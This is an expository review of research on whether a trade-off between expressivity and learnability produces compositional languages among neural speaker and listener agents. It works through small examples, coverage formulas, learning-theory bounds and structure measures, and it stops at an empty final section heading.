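# The trade-off between expressivity and learnability as a source of compositional language, and whether it holds for neural listeners

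## The claim and the terms it uses

A compositional language builds messages from parts that keep their meaning from one message to the next. Anyone who knows "small", "cat" and the English plural ending, for example, can understand "small cats" without having heard the phrase before. In a code of arbitrary labels, such as a list of telephone numbers, knowing some labels doesn't help anyone understand a new one. An influential explanation for compositional structure in human languages is a trade-off between expressivity (a language must let its users tell many meanings apart) and learnability (newcomers must be able to pick it up from limited experience). Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*.

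This explanation of compositional language is cultural rather than genetic. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, contrast it with the view that natural selection gave humans an innate apparatus for structured language. On their account, languages adapt because each generation learns from the one before and passes on what it managed to learn. For about a decade, researchers have also tested the idea on artificial neural networks that must communicate to solve a task. Whether it holds there depends on which languages networks learn easily, which is less obvious for the network that receives the messages than for the one that sends them.

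### Four objects and 256 languages

In this literature a language is a mapping from a set of meanings to messages, each message being a string of symbols. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, illustrate the definition with a world small enough to list in full. It has four objects (a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba and bb). Each object gets one of the four messages, and several objects may share one, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible languages. Here is one of each kind:

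| Object | Compositional | Holistic | Partly degenerate | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba | aa | aa |
| red box | ba | aa | bb | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab | aa | aa |
| red circle | bb | bb | bb | aa |

A language is unambiguous if no two objects share a message. The first object can take any of four messages, the second any of the remaining three, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 unambiguous languages. Of these, 8 are compositional, meaning that each part of the meaning has its own symbol and a fixed rule combines the symbols into messages. There are 8 because there are two options for each of three choices: which position carries the colour, which letter stands for blue and which letter stands for box. The other 16 are holistic, meaning that they give every object its own message but have no consistent system of parts.

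The remaining 232 languages are ambiguous. Four are fully degenerate, with one message for everything, and 228 are partly degenerate, like the one in the table whose messages distinguish colours but not shapes. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) measures expressivity as the number of distinct messages in use divided by the number available. By that measure, the compositional and holistic languages both score 1, the colour-only language 0.5 and the degenerate one 0.25.

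The holistic example is partly regular. Its second letter always gives the shape, a for boxes and b for circles, but its first letter means nothing by itself, since blue is b on a box and a on a circle. All 16 holistic languages have this structure, with one letter that names an attribute and another that has meaning only in combination. With only four objects and two letters, every unambiguous language has some regularity, and Ren and colleagues count as holistic any that is not fully compositional. Smith and colleagues use the same four messages but apply a stricter rule, that the first letter must express the first attribute. Only 4 languages are compositional under that rule, and the one they print as their holistic example would be compositional for Ren and colleagues.

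Compositional languages quickly become rare among unambiguous ones as the world grows. Ren and colleagues use a setting in their experiments with eight colours, eight shapes and two-letter messages over an eight-letter alphabet. For this setting, their formulas give about 3.3 billion compositional languages among roughly 10<sup>89</sup> unambiguous ones. Agents that chose an unambiguous language at random would practically never choose a compositional one, so something has to favour compositional languages for agents to settle on one.

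### The claim in three steps

If people learn a language from one another but never need it to make themselves understood, learning favours degenerate languages, which use the same word for every meaning. The rule "always say aa" is the shortest there is, a learner can hardly get it wrong, and there is no penalty for failing to distinguish meanings.

Suppose two partners talk to each other for a long time and never have to teach anyone else. They only need different messages for different meanings, so any of the 24 unambiguous languages will do. If they start with a holistic language, they have no reason to change it.

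When both demands apply, communication rules out the 232 ambiguous languages. Among the remaining 24, each new generation of learners shifts the balance towards the simplest, which are the 8 compositional ones. Smith and colleagues obtained all three outcomes in a simulation with idealised learners, and experiments with people suggest the same pattern.

The step from "learning alone" to "degenerate" depends on the learner's biases. Several earlier simulations produced structured languages through learning without communication. Smith and colleagues explain that the learners in those models preferred one message per meaning, which prevented degenerate languages, as communication does in the later account. When Brighton, Smith and Kirby removed that preference in 2005, the languages collapsed into a single message. The last step also depends on the learner, because compositional languages must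 be simpler for it than holistic ones. Smith and colleagues built this ranking into their simulation by having learners initially expect degenerate languages most, compositional ones less and holistic ones least. Ordinary neural networks have no such ranking built in by design, so researchers must measure whether they have one.

Unlike the other steps, which are about learners, the middle step is a fact about the task, and it holds for any agents that can store a list.

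### Two games, a speaker and a listener

Researchers put agents under pressure to communicate by having them play a type of game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a message to a listener, who must act on the message without knowing which object the speaker saw. The messages mean nothing at first, and any meaning they acquire comes from playing the game.

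In the referential game, the listener sees several candidate objects and must pick the speaker's. Ren and colleagues used between 2 and 30 candidates. In the reconstruction game, there are no candidates, and the listener must state the value of every attribute. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, chose reconstruction because the number and choice of wrong candidates can influence the language that develops. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) treats the two games as "inherently similar", but they can differ a lot in how much expressivity they require. With the colour-only language from the table, in a referential game with two different candidates picked at random, the colour identifies the speaker's object two times out of three and the listener guesses the rest, so the pair wins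 five rounds in six. In the reconstruction game, the same pair gets the whole object right only half the time.

The speaker and the listener are usually two separate neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using many adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. During training, a program gives the network examples, measures how far its answers are from good ones, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Each round of these adjustments is one training step.

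The speaker receives an object as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each possible colour and shape. It computes a probability for every first letter and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then chooses the second letter the same way, taking the first into account. The listener reads the letters in order and updates an internal state after each. It then uses the final state to compute a score for each candidate or, in the reconstruction game, a probability for each value of each attribute.

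*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) recommends training the two networks differently in simple games of this kind. The listener's task has a known right answer, the object that the speaker saw, so after each round the program can compute how much probability the listener gave to that object and adjust the weights to raise it. This is called supervised learning. The speaker's task has no right answer, because nobody has specified what the message for a blue box should be. The speaker learns from rewards instead. The program makes a message more probable for an object if it led to success and less probable if it led to failure. This is reinforcement learning, and it is noisier because a reward shows that a message worked but not what a better one would have been. *On the role of population heterogeneity* uses a graded version, in which the speaker's reward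 is the negative of the listener's error. Ren and colleagues train both networks, not just the speaker, by reward when they play together.

This procedure rewards expressivity but does not favour compositional languages over holistic ones. *Emergent Communication* (2022) shows, under mild assumptions, that the quantity the two agents minimise splits into two components. One falls as the messages carry more information about the objects, and the other falls as the listener's interpretation of the messages gets closer to the speaker's use of them. Any of the 24 unambiguous languages minimises both components once the listener has learned it. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, accordingly list learnability among the pressures that researchers can add by hand, for instance by replacing a trained network with an untrained one that must learn the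 language.

### What "easy to learn" can mean

The word "learnability" covers at least three quantities, and a language can do well on one of them and badly on another.

One measure of learnability is the number of distinct examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner has seen that a blue box is aa and a blue circle is ab, and assumes that the language is compositional and unambiguous. The second letter must give the shape, so the first letter gives the colour, and red can only be b. These two examples therefore determine the signals for all four messages. A learner who assumes only that the language is unambiguous needs three examples. Sample complexity formalizes this count as the number of examples a given learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability.

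Learning speed is measured in training steps rather than distinct examples. A network may train on the same four pairs thousands of times, and it may master one language in fewer passes than another even though it has trained on every pair in both. In that case the network used just as many distinct examples for the faster language, so the advantage must lie in how the weights change during training.

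Accuracy on unseen meanings measures how well the learner generalizes beyond its training examples. The experimenter trains the network on some combinations of attributes and tests it on others that were held back. Chaabouni and colleagues give the example of agents that see blue triangles and red circles in training and first see blue circles in the test. A network that has memorized its training pairs can score perfectly on them and still fail the test.

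Experiments often measure one kind of learnability and make claims about another. Ren and colleagues reason that a structured mapping is smoother and "has a lower sample complexity", meaning that it takes fewer examples to learn, but they plot performance against training rounds, which measures learning speed. For every new listener, Chaabouni and colleagues report separately how fast it learned the training messages and how accurately it handled messages for unseen meanings.

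Whether regular languages are easier to learn can depend on how learning is tested, as recent work on number words shows. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, trained a small network to read numerals piece by piece and output the number, which is a listener's task. They compared human counting systems with artificial ones, many of them irregular, for the numbers 1 to 99. Small numbers dominated the training, as they do in everyday use, with 1 and 2 making up about three quarters of the examples. Each system's score was the area under the curve of test accuracy over training, which reflects both speed and accuracy. When the test had the same skew as the training, regular systems were no easier than irregular ones, and the regression slope of learnability on irregularity was almost flat at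 −0.020. When the test weighted all numbers equally, the slope was −0.828 and the regular human systems scored highest on average. The systems, network and training regime were the same in both cases, and regularity helped only when the network had to do well on numbers it had rarely seen.

### Two measures of structure

Most languages that neural networks invent fall somewhere between compositional and holistic, so researchers need to measure how compositional a language is. They usually use topographic similarity, which is based on the idea that similar meanings should have similar messages. It is the correlation, across all pairs of meanings, between two distances. The first is the number of attributes in which the two meanings differ (the Hamming distance). The second is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one meaning's message into the other's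 (the edit distance). Topographic similarity is 1 when the two distances are perfectly correlated, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when similar meanings tend to have dissimilar messages.

Four objects make six pairs. For three of the languages above, the distances are these:

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edits, compositional | Edits, holistic | Edits, colour-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
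| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the compositional language the edits match the attributes in every row, so the correlation is 1. For the holistic language, note that both columns contain four 1s and two 2s. The mean of each is 4/3, a distance of 1 lies 1/3 below it and a distance of 2 lies 2/3 above it. Multiplying the two deviations in each row and adding up gives

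−2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = −2/3.

The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5. Ren and colleagues print 0.5 for this language, omitting the minus sign. Their experiments use a different distance between objects, based on the cosine of the angle between the rows of zeros and ones. This also gives −0.5, because the distance increases by the same amount for each attribute that differs.

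All 16 holistic languages have this value. The messages aa and bb are two edits apart, as are ab and ba. A compositional language assigns each of these pairs to two objects that differ in both colour and shape, while a holistic language always assigns each pair to two objects that share a colour or a shape.

The colour-only language has a topographic similarity of 0.5, well above every holistic language, although it uses the same message for a box and a circle of the same colour. For a fully degenerate language the measure is undefined, because all the message distances are zero and correlation requires both variables to vary. Topographic similarity therefore does not measure expressivity, and a high score means little without also knowing how well the agents do in the game.

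Chaabouni and colleagues also object that the measure does not show what kind of structure a language has, and they propose positional disentanglement as a more specific alternative. For each position in the message, they calculate how much information the symbol there gives about each attribute, and subtract the second-highest value from the highest. They divide the difference by the total information the position carries, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and average these numbers over all positions to get the language's score. A language scores 1 if every position is about one attribute only.

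The compositional language in the table scores 1 on this measure as well. The holistic one scores 0.5, compared with −0.5 for topographic similarity, because its second letter depends only on shape while its first letter, taken alone, reveals neither colour nor shape. The colour-only language scores 1 because both of its letters depend only on colour, so this measure also does not detect lost distinctions. The two measures can also disagree on unambiguous, highly structured languages. In one miniature language that Chaabouni and colleagues constructed, two positions together encode one attribute and a third position encodes the other. Its positional disentanglement is 1, but its topographic similarity is 0.82.

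### Why networks need evidence of their own

Limited memory plausibly explains why people prefer structured languages. A few dozen arbitrary labels are hard to remember, and labels built from reusable parts are easier. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, point out that networks typically have far more weights than their task requires, enough to memorise an unstructured language. They suspect that this spare capacity removes much of the pressure towards simplicity. This is a good argument about final accuracy, but it leaves open whether a network learns a compositional language sooner, or from fewer examples, than a holistic one it could also memorise.

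Human participants in these experiments usually take turns at speaking and listening, and use the same memory for both. In most network experiments, the speaker and listener are separate networks with different tasks. The speaker must produce the exact string for an object. The listener must recover the object from the string, and in the referential game it needs only enough information to rule out the other candidates. A degenerate language, which uses aa for every object, is the easiest possible language for a speaker to learn, but a listener can learn nothing from it because aa fits every object equally well. The first step of the claim, that learning alone favours degenerate languages, therefore describes how a speaker learns, and it has no obvious counterpart for an agent whose only task is to recover meanings.

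A listener can receive a compositional message without treating it as compositional. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, examines simple listeners that learn by reward and keep a separate record for each complete message. They can play the game perfectly when messages consist of one part for colour and one for type of clothing. But if they lose the meaning of one part, they also lose the meaning of the other, because they had connected "red" only with whole messages. People in comparable experiments do use the parts, and work out new combinations from them. Freeborn's remedy is a listener that learns from each part separately, which amounts to a simple neural network, so the failure need not extend to neural listeners in general. Still, how a listener responds to structure depends on how it is built and trained. Experiments on neural listeners are therefore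 needed to find out whether they learn compositional languages more easily than holistic ones, and in which sense of "easily".

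## How many examples a language takes to learn

A learner who has met only part of a language can often work out how to express the remaining messages if the language is compositional, but can only guess if it is holistic. Brighton's *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission* (2002) models this mathematically, in terms of sample complexity (the number of examples a learner needs) rather than learning speed. Smith, Kirby and Brighton's *Iterated Learning* (2003) gives a shorter version of the model.

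### Coverage

Suppose a language has N meanings, and a learner hears R randomly chosen meanings, each with its message. The same meaning may come up more than once. One random example misses a particular meaning with probability 1 − 1/N, so all R examples miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)<sup>R</sup>. A learner of a holistic language can reproduce only what it has heard. On average it can therefore express this share of the meanings:

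1 − (1 − 1/N)<sup>R</sup>

A compositional language with F attributes of V values each has V<sup>F</sup> meanings but only F × V parts. The learner can express a meaning once it has met each of its values, in whatever combinations. The examples all miss a particular value with probability (1 − 1/V)<sup>R</sup>, and the attributes vary independently, so the expected share is:

(1 − (1 − 1/V)<sup>R</sup>)<sup>F</sup>

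These formulas assume that every meaning belongs to exactly one object. Smith, Kirby and Brighton use a slightly longer version because their model assigns meanings to objects at random, so some meanings go unused while others occur twice.

With eight colours and eight shapes, the setting that Ren and colleagues used, there are 64 meanings and the formulas give these shares:

| Examples heard | Holistic language | Compositional language |
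|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 24% |
| 10 | 15% | 54% |
| 20 | 27% | 87% |
| 50 | 54% | 99.7% |
| 147 | 90% | over 99.9% |

To learn an expected 90% of the meanings, a learner needs 147 examples of the holistic language but only 23 of the compositional one. The gap widens quickly as the number of meanings grows. If each object also has one of eight sizes, there are 512 meanings, and the learner needs 1,178 examples of the holistic language but only 26 of the compositional one to reach the same 90%.

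Smith, Kirby and Brighton use these shares to predict which languages survive iterated learning, a chain in which each learner is taught from the output of the previous one. Each learner hears only part of the language, a limit called the transmission bottleneck. A learner who has no message for a meaning stays silent or invents something, and either way the old message is lost. When each learner hears 20 examples, a holistic language loses almost three quarters of its messages per generation, and a compositional language loses about 13%.

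The compositional language's advantage is greatest when the learner hears a moderate number of examples. After one example, a learner can express only one meaning in either language, because one colour and one shape make only one combination, and after 300 examples a learner can express nearly every meaning in either language. The difference between the shares of meanings that the two learners can express peaks at 24 examples, at 61 percentage points. The ratio peaks earlier, at about ten examples, when the compositional learner can express 3.7 times as many meanings as the other learner.

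Smith, Kirby and Brighton report that the advantage is greatest when the bottleneck is tight. They measure relative stability, the compositional share divided by the sum of both shares, for learners who have met 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the objects. A value of 0.5 means no advantage. In the 64-object world, relative stability is 0.78 at both 10% and 20%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.53 at 90%. This is consistent with the advantage also disappearing at one or two examples, because the smallest fraction they test, 10%, corresponds to about seven examples.

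### Worlds too small or too sparse for syntax

Reusable parts help only if different meanings share them. Smith, Kirby and Brighton found that compositional language had a large advantage when meanings had many attributes or values. The advantage shrank again when the space of possible meanings became too large for the fixed number of objects in it, because few objects then had a value in common. In the extreme case, where no two of eight objects share a colour or shape, a learner must meet all eight whether or not the language is compositional.

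Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, derived a threshold of this kind from a different starting point, a model of natural selection. They used it to work out when people who combine nouns and verbs communicate more successfully than people who have one word for each whole event. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, set out the derivation.

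In this model people are born knowing no words. Each person has b occasions in a lifetime to learn a word and remembers it with probability q. A word that makes up a share φ of all speech therefore passes from each person who knows it to bqφ others on average. The word dies out if bqφ is below 1, and if bqφ is above 1, the share of the population that knows the word settles at 1 − 1/(bqφ).

Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and a fraction p of the n<sup>2</sup> combinations are events worth talking about. Without syntax, people need pn<sup>2</sup> words, and each has the ratio bq/(pn<sup>2</sup>). With syntax, they need n nouns and n verbs, and each has the ratio bq<sub>s</sub>/(2n). Here q<sub>s</sub> is the probability of remembering a noun or verb, which is probably a little lower than q because the learner must also remember what kind of word it is. Keeping 64 event words in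 use takes more than 64 remembered words per lifetime, while eight nouns and eight verbs can describe the same 64 events and take more than 16.

Fewer words to learn does not settle the matter, because a sentence fails if either person lacks either word. When the ratios are large, two people can discuss an event with probability of about 1 − 2/ratio if it has a single word, and about 1 − 3/ratio if it takes a noun and a verb. (The number is 3 rather than 4 because someone who knows the noun has probably lived longer, and so is more likely to know the verb too.) Inserting the two ratios and comparing gives the condition for syntax to pay:

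n > 3q/(pq<sub>s</sub>)

The product np is the average number of relevant events in which a given noun or verb occurs. If nouns and verbs are as easy to remember as event words, syntax helps only when np exceeds three. In a world of two colours and two shapes, np is two even if all four combinations are relevant, so the model predicts no benefit from syntax. With eight colours and eight shapes, np is eight and the model predicts a benefit, but if only a quarter of those 64 combinations are relevant, np drops to two and the benefit disappears.

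Natural selection and cultural transmission are different processes, so this threshold doesn't apply directly to languages that change by being learned. But both models imply that a compositional language has little advantage in a world where parts seldom recur. In both, the learner also starts with the right parts.

### Counting the possible languages

Statistical learning theory offers a more general way to bound sample complexity, which counts the languages that a learner considers possible. Let H be a finite set of candidate languages that includes the true one, and let the learner choose any candidate that fits all the examples so far. Consider a candidate that gives the wrong message for more than a share ε of the meanings. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>.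 There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them still fits is below |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. To push this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For 64 objects and 64 two-letter messages there are 64! unambiguous languages, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 205. Of these, 2 × (8!)<sup>2</sup> are compositional, because there are 8! ways to assign letters to colours, 8! ways to assign letters to shapes, and two choices for which position carries the colour. The natural logarithm of this number is about 22. For a learner to make at most 10% errors with 95% certainty, 2,082 examples are therefore enough if it considers every unambiguous language possible, and 249 are enough if it considers only compositional ones.

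These numbers of examples are sufficient but not necessary. For a language with 64 messages, the bound is 2,082 examples, although a learner who simply memorises reaches an expected 90% after 147. The bound is loose partly because the derivation treats every wrong candidate as only just bad enough to count, when most unambiguous languages disagree with the true one almost everywhere. The derivation also adds up the candidates' chances of remaining consistent with the examples as if no two could do so together. A larger bound therefore doesn't prove that a learner needs more examples.

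The required number of examples here is the fewest a helpful teacher could use. A learner who considers only compositional languages needs eight. These can show all eight shapes and seven of the colours, with one colour appearing twice to reveal which position carries colour, and the learner can work out the last colour by elimination. A learner who considers every unambiguous language needs 63, because any two meanings it has not seen could still swap messages. The difference between the two learners therefore doesn't depend on a loose bound.

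### The learner behind the number

The calculations so far have changed the learner along with the language. In the coverage argument, one learner memorises the holistic language and another recombines parts of the compositional one. In the learning-theory argument, the set H shrinks from 64! languages to 2 × (8!)<sup>2</sup>. Neither comparison shows that the same learner needs fewer examples to learn a compositional language than a holistic one.

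A language's sample complexity depends on which other languages are in H and on the learner's preferences among them. If H contains just one language, the learner needs no examples, however irregular that language is. If H contains all 64! unambiguous languages and the learner has no preference among them, a compositional language is as hard to learn as any other. After 20 different examples, 44! languages still fit, one for each way to assign the remaining 44 messages.

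Changing the learner can even reverse the ranking. Take any holistic language and a learner who sorts objects by a scrambled scheme that makes that language regular. This learner also considers 2 × (8!)<sup>2</sup> languages, and it learns the holistic language from as few examples as an ordinary learner needs for a compositional one. Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005), in *Language as an evolutionary system*, accept the general point, quoting an observation from machine learning that no general-purpose learning method works equally well in every domain. Zuidema, in *How the poverty of the stimulus solves the poverty of the stimulus*, notes that a language can adapt to the peculiarities of its learners when one learner's output is the next one's input. A chain of learners with the scrambled scheme would presumably develop a language that looked holistic to everyone else.

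A preference among languages can do the same work as a smaller set of candidates. Let P(L) be the weight that a learner gives to language L before seeing any examples (its prior), with all the weights adding up to 1. If the learner chooses the candidate with the greatest weight among those that fit, the bound becomes

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/P(L)) + ln(1/δ)),

and each language now has a number of its own, relative to that prior. Suppose a learner gives half its weight to the compositional languages, divided equally, and spreads the other half over all unambiguous languages. With the same 10% and 95% as before, 256 examples are enough for a compositional language and 2,089 for a holistic one. Keeping holistic languages in consideration raises the compositional figure by only seven examples. What matters is that the learner prefers the compositional languages, not that it excludes the others.

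Smith, Kirby and Brighton acknowledge that their coverage formula assumes "the strongest possible generalization capacity". Their ideal learner stores pairs of an attribute value and a piece of a message, so it must already know which attributes the language distinguishes, where each message divides and which piece belongs to which attribute. An actual learner has to discover these things, and the formula leaves out the examples needed to do so.

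They relaxed the assumption in a simulation with small networks. Each network had a node for every complete meaning and every partial meaning, such as "value 2 on the first attribute, anything on the second", and similar nodes for messages. When the network was given a meaning with its message, it strengthened every connection between two active nodes and weakened every connection between an active and an inactive one. To produce a message for a meaning, it compared all ways of dividing the two into parts and chose the message with the strongest connections. The network could therefore link whole meanings to whole messages, or parts of meanings to parts of messages.

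The simulation ran 1,000 chains under each condition. When each learner saw the whole of the previous language, most chains ended with a holistic one. When each learner saw about 40% of the objects, highly compositional languages were common after 50 generations, and more common when the objects shared many values. The coverage argument thus holds for learners who can recombine but don't have to. But the designers built in nodes for all the possible divisions, and ordinary networks have no such nodes. *Learning biases and language evolution* attributes compositional structure in a related model to the learners' biases as well as to sparse data.

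### A claimed proof about speakers

In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019) studied neural agents' languages for pairs of numbers, such as "two As and three Bs". In an appendix, they say it can be proved that a compositional language has a lower sample complexity than any other kind of non-degenerate language, and that speakers therefore learn it more easily. They conclude that only the listener's ease of learning needs testing. For the proof they cite Vapnik's textbook *Statistical Learning Theory*, but they don't name a theorem or give a derivation.

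The claim is false of languages alone because, as explained above, a speaker with no preference among unambiguous languages needs as many examples to learn a compositional language as to learn a holistic one. The claim is true of the bound if the examples are random and independent, the speaker has a prior that gives every compositional language more weight than every other non-degenerate one, and the speaker chooses the language with the most weight among those that fit the examples. Even then, the theorem would only give a smaller number of examples that is certainly enough, and a separate argument would have to show that the speaker really needs fewer. The prior is the decisive condition, and whether a neural speaker behaves as if it had such a prior is an empirical question.

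The argument also applies equally to speakers and listeners. A language that is unambiguous or compositional remains so when read backwards, from message to object, so the listener in a reconstruction game has the same 64! unambiguous languages and 2 × (8!)<sup>2</sup> compositional ones as the speaker. But Guo and colleagues found one kind of input for which listeners learned a non-compositional language sooner, so these counts alone can't prove that either agent will learn a compositional language sooner.

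That experiment measured learning speed, so it cannot confirm or refute a claim about sample complexity. It used only 35 or 36 meanings, and according to the paper, learners see messages for all of them. Ren and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, cite Vapnik as well but present the link between structure and sample complexity as an intuition. They extend it to listeners, reasoning that an irregular mapping lets a listener infer less about unseen pairs. They then test both agents.

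### Compositional languages as short descriptions

If neural networks do have a suitable preference, it is most likely a preference for simple rules. This would help only if compositional languages are simpler than holistic ones, and checking that requires a measure of simplicity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

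*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) compares unambiguous mappings by this standard. Specifying a compositional language for 64 objects takes about 32 bits, which cover two assignments of eight letters and the order of the positions. Specifying one of all 64! unambiguous languages takes about 296 bits. The paper concludes that any compositional mapping has a much lower Kolmogorov complexity than a typical non-compositional one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Understanding Simplicity Bias Towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, make the stronger claim that compositional mappings are the simplest of all unambiguous mappings by coding length, which is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

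There are far fewer short programs than languages, so almost all of the 64! languages need long ones, but some irregular-looking languages have short ones too. For example, if the colours, shapes and letters are numbered from 0 to 7, the first letter can give the colour and the second the sum of colour and shape, minus 8 if the sum exceeds 7. Every object then has its own message, but the second letter can't be interpreted without the first. This language takes only a few more words to describe than a compositional one. The 16 holistic languages in the world of four objects are all of this type, so in that world a compositional language has hardly any advantage in description length. Experimenters who create a holistic language by shuffling messages will practically never draw such a case from 64! possibilities, so they are comparing compositional languages with ones that have no short description.

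Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, build expressivity and simplicity into a single measure. They start from a set of representations, Z, such as the lists of numbers inside a network that stand for different scenes, and a set of sentences, W, that describe them. The compositionality of Z is the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The numerator, K(Z), is the length of the shortest program that outputs all the representations. It is small if the representations are all alike, so a degenerate system gets a low score. The denominator, K(Z|W), is the length of the shortest program that outputs the representations when given the sentences. This program contains a rule for interpreting the sentences, and corrections wherever the rule is inexact. It is long for a holistic system, whose rule is a table with an entry for every sentence. For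 sentences of M words from a vocabulary of V, the table has V<sup>M</sup> entries. If each word contributes its own piece of meaning, the rule needs only about V entries. With a vocabulary of eight words and sentences of six words, the holistic table has 262,144 entries, while the word-by-word rule has 8, or 48 if a word can mean something different in each position.

In tests on artificial data, the measure fell as the meaning of each word depended more on its neighbours. It rose with sentence length when the size of the representations was held constant, because more of the content came from combining words. Topographic similarity fell with sentence length in the same test.

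The interpretation rule maps sentences to meanings, which is the listener's task. Elmoznino and colleagues see their ratio as a formal version of the idea that compositionality comes from competing pressures for expressivity and compression, and they argue that simple interpretation rules generalise better to new sentences. The theory doesn't predict how many examples a listener needs. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, and a network in training doesn't search through programs in order of length, so whether it ends up with a short one depends on the training procedure.

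### Whether gradient training prefers them

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, and Ren and Sutherland write that a bias towards simplicity is "usually an intrinsic property" of this kind of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster, and explains this by analysing how training changes the network's predictions.

Such an effect can arise in a very small speaker that has one weight from each attribute value to each letter in each position, with no intermediate layers. In the compositional language from the four-object table, the word for the blue box is aa. A training step on the blue box strengthens the connection from "blue" to an initial a, which also makes the word for the blue circle more likely to start with a, as it should. In the holistic language, the word for the blue box starts with b and the word for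 the blue circle with a, so a step that helps with one hurts the other. Over all four objects these effects cancel out, and the speaker can never learn the first letter. A network with intermediate layers can learn it, but it must first learn to respond to particular combinations of colour and shape.

The advantage in this example comes from the input as much as from the training procedure. If the input had one position for each whole object, rather than one for each colour and each shape, the blue box and the blue circle would share no weights. A training step on one would not affect the other, and the speaker would learn both languages equally fast. A listener that names colour and shape separately benefits as the first speaker does, because messages that start with the same letter share weights. In a referential game, the benefit also depends on how the network represents the candidates.

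Training has an even earlier bias, towards ignoring the input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows that networks begin by giving the same answer to every input, the one that best fits the average of the correct outputs. The paper proves this for linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants that don't depend on the input) and also finds it in more complex networks. A speaker in this phase resembles a user of a degenerate language, since its messages carry no information about the object. But the phase doesn't favour compositional languages over holistic ones. If a language assigns all 64 two-letter messages to 64 objects, every letter occurs eight times in each position whether the language is compositional or holistic, so the best constant answer is the same.

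What counts as simple for a network also depends on the data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that characteristics of the training data determine whether a language model's simplicity bias favours a rule based on the linear order of words or one based on the hierarchy of phrases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the bias as a form of two-part compression, which minimises the combined length of the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The features that networks rely on match those an optimal compressor would use, and they change with the amount of data.

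The 64-object world shows why the amount of data should matter. Listing messages one by one takes about 6 bits per object, while the full compositional rule takes about 32 bits in total. The rule becomes shorter than the list at six objects, so a learner that compressed its data optimally would switch from memorising to generalising after very few examples. This calculation assumes that the learner can write the rule in few bits, which again depends on it having the right parts available.

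Experiments with images suggest that networks don't always use compositional structure when it is there. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), Denamganaï and Walker had agents communicate about pictures of a heart. In the smallest version, the heart could be in eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, which again makes 64 meanings. The agents trained on 48 of them and were tested on the other 16. Every horizontal and every vertical position occurred in training, so the ideal compositional learner of the coverage argument would have understood all 16. Across this and larger versions with pictures, they found no correlation between the topographic similarity of the agents' language in training and their accuracy on new combinations. The languages were the agents' own and only partly compositional, so the result doesn't show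 what a listener would do with a perfectly regular one.

In later work, *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker and a listener to reconstruct images. The language was more compositional, as measured by topographic similarity, and the reconstructions more accurate than with earlier methods. They changed several parts of the training at once, so the better accuracy may not be due to the more compositional language. They also argue that unseen combinations can be reconstructed from a small random training set only because the images themselves have compositional structure, and they prove that a random training set will very probably contain every value of every attribute. One of their datasets has 480,000 combinations of six attributes, none with more than 15 values. By the reasoning behind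 the coverage formula, 100 random images from it would include every value with a probability of about 98%.

Networks normally train on far more than 100 images, so they encounter every value long before training ends. Elberg and colleagues point out that in most deep-learning versions of iterated learning, including their own, the bottleneck does not limit the number of examples a learner receives. The coverage argument therefore explains little in these cases. Any advantage that compositional languages still have in such chains must come largely from how fast networks learn them or how well networks generalise.

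## Simulated rational learners and experiments with people

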